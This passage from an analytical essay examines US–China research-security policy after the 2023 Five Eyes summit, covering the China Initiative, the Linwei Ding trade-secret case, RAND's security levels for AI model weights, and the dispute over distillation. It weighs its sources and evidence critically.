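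Civil rights groups had campaigned against the programme, and their comments from that time are about it rather than the summit. The Washington Times (2022) reported that Asian Americans Advancing Justice welcomed the programme's end but wanted to know how the government would dismantle it. In *Justice Department to end Trump-era program targeting threats posed by China*, Lynch quoted another critic, who warned against using national security as an excuse to deny Asian American and immigrant scientists their civil liberties.

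Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of that 45% feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Even so, 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

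These percentages are probably too high. The researchers had no complete list of such scientists to draw a random sample from, and they ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's case. People who felt threatened had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the likely biases exaggerate the programme's effect, though two similar surveys gave consistent results. Respondents also had other reasons to feel unsafe, with 65% citing anti-Asian hate and violence, almost as many as the 67% who cited government investigations. The answers date from more than a year before the summit, so they can't show how scientists reacted to it.

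The study's evidence on people who left is weaker. Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to estimate that in 2021 scientists in most fields were returning to China at five to six times the 2005–2010 rate. But by 2018 they were already returning at three to five times the 2005–2010 rate. The programme may have sped up returns that began for other reasons, such as better salaries and laboratories in China, and the number who returned is still small compared with the number who stayed.

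The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, ran its own investigations into undeclared foreign ties. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that after those investigations, scientists who had worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences and their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study reported harm to their research, and two had lost NIH funding for several years. The NIH director later acknowledged a "difficult climate" for Asian American researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*.

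### Advice to universities, and the rules that followed

The chiefs insisted they did not want to close universities off. McCallum said it would be "crazy" to try, and asked universities only to avoid the worst risks, such as a doctoral student in advanced robotics sponsored by the Chinese army. Vigneault said Canada did not tell universities whom to hire, but did warn them about seven Chinese universities with links to the army. Wray saw nothing inherently wrong with Chinese talent programmes, though he thought China could abuse them to steal research that American taxpayers had paid for.

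McCallum cited an MI5 survey as evidence that advice works. It found that 84% of the universities that had received MI5's Trusted Research guidance had changed how they make decisions and think about these threats. He did not say how many universities answered or what they had changed. A change as small as adding a question to a form could have counted, and administrators have some incentive to give the security service the answer it wants. The figure suggests that universities read the guidance, but the survey, as McCallum described it, did not show whether they lost less research or turned away harmless partners as a result.

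American policy has since moved well beyond advice. A 1985 directive keeps research intended for publication as free of restrictions as possible. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), by Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises universities, describes how the government has been narrowing that freedom. A presidential memorandum of January 2021, before the summit, led federal agencies to demand more information about researchers' foreign ties. According to Mondaq, universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run security programmes covering matters such as computer networks and foreign travel.

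Opponents have stopped some proposals. In December 2025 congressional negotiators left the SAFE Research Act out of the annual defence bill. *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that physicists and university associations had objected to the act, which would have denied federal grants to researchers with broadly defined "affiliations" with hostile foreign entities. The bill kept a milder rule that discourages the Pentagon from funding basic research done with certain Russian and Chinese institutions but allows exceptions.

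Federal agencies tightened their own rules in 2026. In July the National Science Foundation moved from approving projects with restricted institutions case by case to banning them, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). The Pentagon added some of China's most prominent universities to its own list. Experts quoted in China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) said this would damage American research. China Daily is a government newspaper, but the objection is serious if ASPI is right about where the most-cited papers now come from.

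*Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported in October that the Pentagon had also ordered 30 American universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding. The reviews ended more than 80 collaborations, according to *Moolenaar* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), a press release from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar. Six days earlier, he had argued for putting further restrictions into law in *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The number of cancelled projects is a poor measure of success because it doesn't show how many carried a real risk of theft or what the universities gave up by ending them.

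## From the summit to the protection of frontier AI

Efforts to stop states from stealing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have grown a great deal since October 2023, but little connects them to the summit. RAND's researchers, the prosecutors in the Google case, Anthropic and the Five Eyes' own cyber agencies do not seem to have cited it, so it appears that no later work on the subject names the summit. Somebody may have mentioned it in a speech or a hearing, but no known statement ties a particular measure to the panel.

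A few later texts repeat the chiefs' claims without naming the chiefs. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) recalled that officials had "long warned" of Beijing's efforts to obtain American intellectual property. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* accused China of "stealing America's best work". In a commentary on the American and Chinese presidents' meeting in May 2026, CSIS cited the intelligence agencies' view that China is the most persistent cyber threat. Such claims were common in Washington before the panel, so repeating them is not evidence of its influence. RAND's work on security, the court rulings, the AI companies' measures, the statements on distillation and the Five Eyes' AI warning of June 2026 merely came after the panel.

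The dates also count against a strong link. In July 2023, three months before the panel, seven AI companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the White House to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described the executive order President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, which required developers of powerful models to report who held the weights and how they protected them. Orders of that length take months to draft, so officials had probably decided on this requirement before Wray said in California that China wanted to steal "our AI". The summit may have made some executives more willing to listen to their security staff, but nobody seems to have said so publicly.

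### Why model weights are a special target

Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's head of security, told VentureBeat that an attacker with the whole file of a model's weights would have "the entire neural network". Copied weights are a finished product, unlike a stolen turbine design, which is useful only to a company that can build turbines.

The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the tens of thousands the owner may have used for months to train it. A model with a trillion parameters (also called weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Twenty-five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold one copy, and running it requires somewhat more memory. American limits on chip sales to China would therefore hinder training a model much more than running a stolen one, unless the thief wanted to serve millions of customers.

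Two terabytes is also a lot of data to move unnoticed. The transfer takes about half an hour at 1 gigabyte a second, but about six months at 1 megabit (125,000 bytes) a second. A company that limits how fast data can leave the computers holding its weights gives its security staff months instead of minutes to notice a theft, and the model may be out of date by the time the transfer finishes.

Such a limit is practical because a model's ordinary output is small. Someone reading an answer as it appears receives perhaps 200 bytes a second, so even 1 megabit a second can carry about 600 conversations. But a service with a million simultaneous users sends out 200 megabytes a second, and at that rate the whole file could leave in under three hours. A single limit for the entire service would therefore give little protection, so the company has to set limits on smaller groups of machines and check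 what they send. It also has to control who can reach the file, since a limit on network traffic does not stop an employee from copying the file to a portable drive.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used framework for this problem comes from RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US government. RAND published an interim report in October 2023 and the final report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in May 2024. Dan Lahav, a co-author, runs the security company Irregular. According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the final report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one.

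The report then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals who make a moderate effort or are not after this company in particular.
- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders.
- Level 4: standard operations by the most capable state hacking agencies.
- Level 5: operations that those agencies treat as a top priority.

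If the chiefs were right about how much China wants American AI, the leading developers need at least level 4, and probably level 5. Among other measures, Nevo and colleagues recommend that companies keep fewer copies of the weights, let fewer people reach them, watch for disloyal insiders and pay outsiders to test their defences. These measures are harder to carry out because researchers use the weights every day. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said some researchers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, but expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres.

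Level 5 is still a goal, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to set out its requirements. The standard describes security that "could plausibly thwart" agencies whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. The word "plausibly" is sensible because outsiders cannot test a defence against methods they have never seen. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national effort to reach that level, partly because AI will make less well-funded attackers more capable.

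### The Google engineer

The best-documented recent theft of AI technology involved information about Google's AI hardware and software, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google combines into supercomputers for training large models. A Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023, while still at Google, he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in China. He had taken the files months before the chiefs spoke, but he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before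 he left Google.

Prosecutors charged the former Google engineer in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* presented the verdict as proof of theft "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China".

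An economic espionage conviction in an American court requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of this and threw out all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft counts. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

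On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported a fine of $2,500, but Business Today reported $25,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts and Ding is appealing his conviction.

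On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the Chinese start-up programme that had given it seed money and three entities linked to that programme. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). That law concerns significant theft of American trade secrets and does not require proof that a foreign government benefited, so the sanctions do not resolve the judge's objection. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets, ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported.

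The case supports what the chiefs said about insiders, since Ding kept copying files for a year, but so far it does not support their larger claim that the Chinese state directs such theft. Ding had applied to a government talent programme, and prosecutors pointed to plans to rebuild Google's system for China's needs, but the judge did not think this showed that he was working for the Chinese government. As in the wind-turbine case, the court record shows that someone stole technology for a Chinese company's use but contains much less evidence about the government's role.

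### What companies and the US government have done

Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, when it released what was then its most capable model. Among other measures, it began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. It said the new standard was not meant to stop a state that specifically targeted the company. The standard therefore did not yet reach levels 4 and 5 on RAND's scale.

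In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a new model, partly for security. Amodei, its chief executive, announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei had already called for slower AI development in a September essay, as noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

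The delay is a real disadvantage for a company whose American rivals are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. But six weeks is little time to change how a data centre works, so the improvements probably fall well short of level 5. Outsiders also cannot check them, and Anthropic has good reason not to publish the details.

Federal policy on weights has been less steady. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Later that month Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, ending the reporting duty, and in May his Commerce Department dropped the export rule. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 told defence, intelligence and other agencies to help AI developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders, but developers can decline the help.

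In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by shutting off access for everyone, according to Axios. These steps restricted access to the models rather than securing their weights against theft, so someone with a stolen copy could still have used it without Anthropic's permission.

### The dispute over distillation

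In 2026 the debate widened to include distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another without taking its weights. A developer sends the stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities. Limits on outgoing data hardly affect this, because answers are what customers pay for and they take up little space. Ten million answers of 4 kilobytes each come to 40 gigabytes, a fiftieth of the 2-terabyte file.

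In February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose, according to Axios. CSIS said that three major American developers had reported such attacks and that the US government had accused China of conducting them. By July senior American officials were talking publicly about investigations and sanctions.

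China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) responded on 27 July. In a statement published in English, it accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and said the charges had no factual basis. This resembles the foreign ministry's standard denial, but the commerce ministry also gave reasons, which makes its statement more useful than Mao Ning's reply in October 2023.

One reason the ministry gave was that Chinese companies release their models very close to the release dates of the American ones, which would leave little time to copy them. This is a weak argument, because a developer can collect answers from the previous American model while its own is still in training. The ministry also said that some Chinese models already lead in certain abilities, but did not say which. It separately praised Chinese results in front-end coding. Axios supported this in June, when it reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese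 company Z.ai, was second only to Fable in a ranking of web development. But a lead in one field doesn't rule out distillation, because a model can learn from another and still overtake it in some abilities.

In support of its charge of double standards, MOFCOM said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The claim is plausible, though the ministry named no companies. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, often under licences that allow distillation, whereas Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's answers. The American complaint about broken terms and disguised accounts is therefore stronger than a complaint about distillation in general. The ministry also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had urged Washington not to cut off Chinese open models, but they were defending their own access to those models, not the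 conduct Anthropic alleged.

Whether any of this is theft depends on the definition of theft. The person querying the model never sees its weights and may have paid for every answer. Obama and Xi's 2015 pledge does not clearly apply, since it concerns hacking to steal trade secrets. Anthropic's accusation also rests largely on its own account records, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust it, much as they did with the chiefs' unnamed cases.

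### The Five Eyes warning of June 2026

The Five Eyes returned to AI on 22 June 2026, when their cyber security agencies published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint statement addressed to business leaders. The agencies warned that frontier models would fundamentally change both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

The signatories of the call to action held different posts from the five people who spoke at Stanford in 2023. Catriona Robinson, who heads New Zealand's cyber security centre, signed for New Zealand, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026). The head of the country's security service had spoken in 2023. A cyber security director from the National Security Agency signed for the United States, as CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reported, though that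 agency had no speaker at Stanford.

In 2023 the chiefs mainly wanted companies to keep their technology away from China, whereas the 2026 statement asked companies to prepare for attackers who use AI, whoever they are. It said AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between when a software flaw is discovered and when it is exploited, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*. CyberScoop took the agencies to mean that hacking abilities like those of Fable 5 would be widely available within the year, even if AI companies tried to restrict them. The statement is closer to Wray's remarks about AI as a tool for criminals and spies than to his sentence about the theft of AI.

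The worries about model theft and AI-assisted hacking overlap. Anthropic can refuse a request for help with a break-in, or close the account of someone who keeps asking, but whoever steals the weights can run the model without those checks. However, if models that anyone can download soon have similar abilities, keeping the weights safe only gives defenders some extra months to repair their software.

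### What a thief would gain and what secrecy costs

That possibility is also the main reason to doubt that theft matters as much as the chiefs implied. In June 2026 one leaderboard ranked the Chinese model GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2 cost about 20% as much to run, according to Axios. Amodei said American models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A state has less reason to risk a difficult theft if its own developers could match the stolen model within a year. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that China may have better models that it has not made public, in which case it would gain even less from theft.

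Defenders of strict security can reply that a few months matter a lot when the model is good at breaking into computers. The models most worth stealing are also the newest ones, which the company may not have released at all, so comparisons between public models understate what a thief would gain. And the Chinese lead over everyone else doesn't reduce the value of a stolen model to a criminal group or a state without good developers. These are good reasons to protect the strongest models but much weaker reasons to protect one that is a year old, so a company could sensibly relax its precautions as each model ages.

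Secrecy also has drawbacks, especially when it covers ideas. In a later report, RAND extended its framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind progress in AI. A company can keep model weights in a few secure places, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. No reasonable limit on outgoing data would have caught the 500 documents in Ding's case. To protect insights to the same standard as weights, a company would have to restrict what its researchers publish and tell one another, which would slow its own work. McCallum made a related point on the panel, saying it would be "a false victory" to make the average start-up as hard a target as MI5, according to the Hoover Institution transcript.

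Staff vetting revives a problem from the China Initiative. Many AI researchers come from China, and a company that treats them all as suspects will lose some of them. Ding was a Chinese national, but screening by nationality would also miss other insiders who pose a risk. Prosecutors have accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and argued that he should stay in custody because of his wealth and ties to Saudi Arabia, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The claim about his ties is not an allegation that he worked for the Saudi state.

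For weights, a company can avoid much of this by limiting access for everyone. Most employees can use a model through an interface like the one customers use, and never need to copy the weights. For the few who do, the company can require two people to approve any transfer, a rule that applies equally to an engineer from Shanghai and one from Ohio. No comparable rule exists for know-how, and an engineer who has learned to train a frontier model can take much of that knowledge to the next employer.
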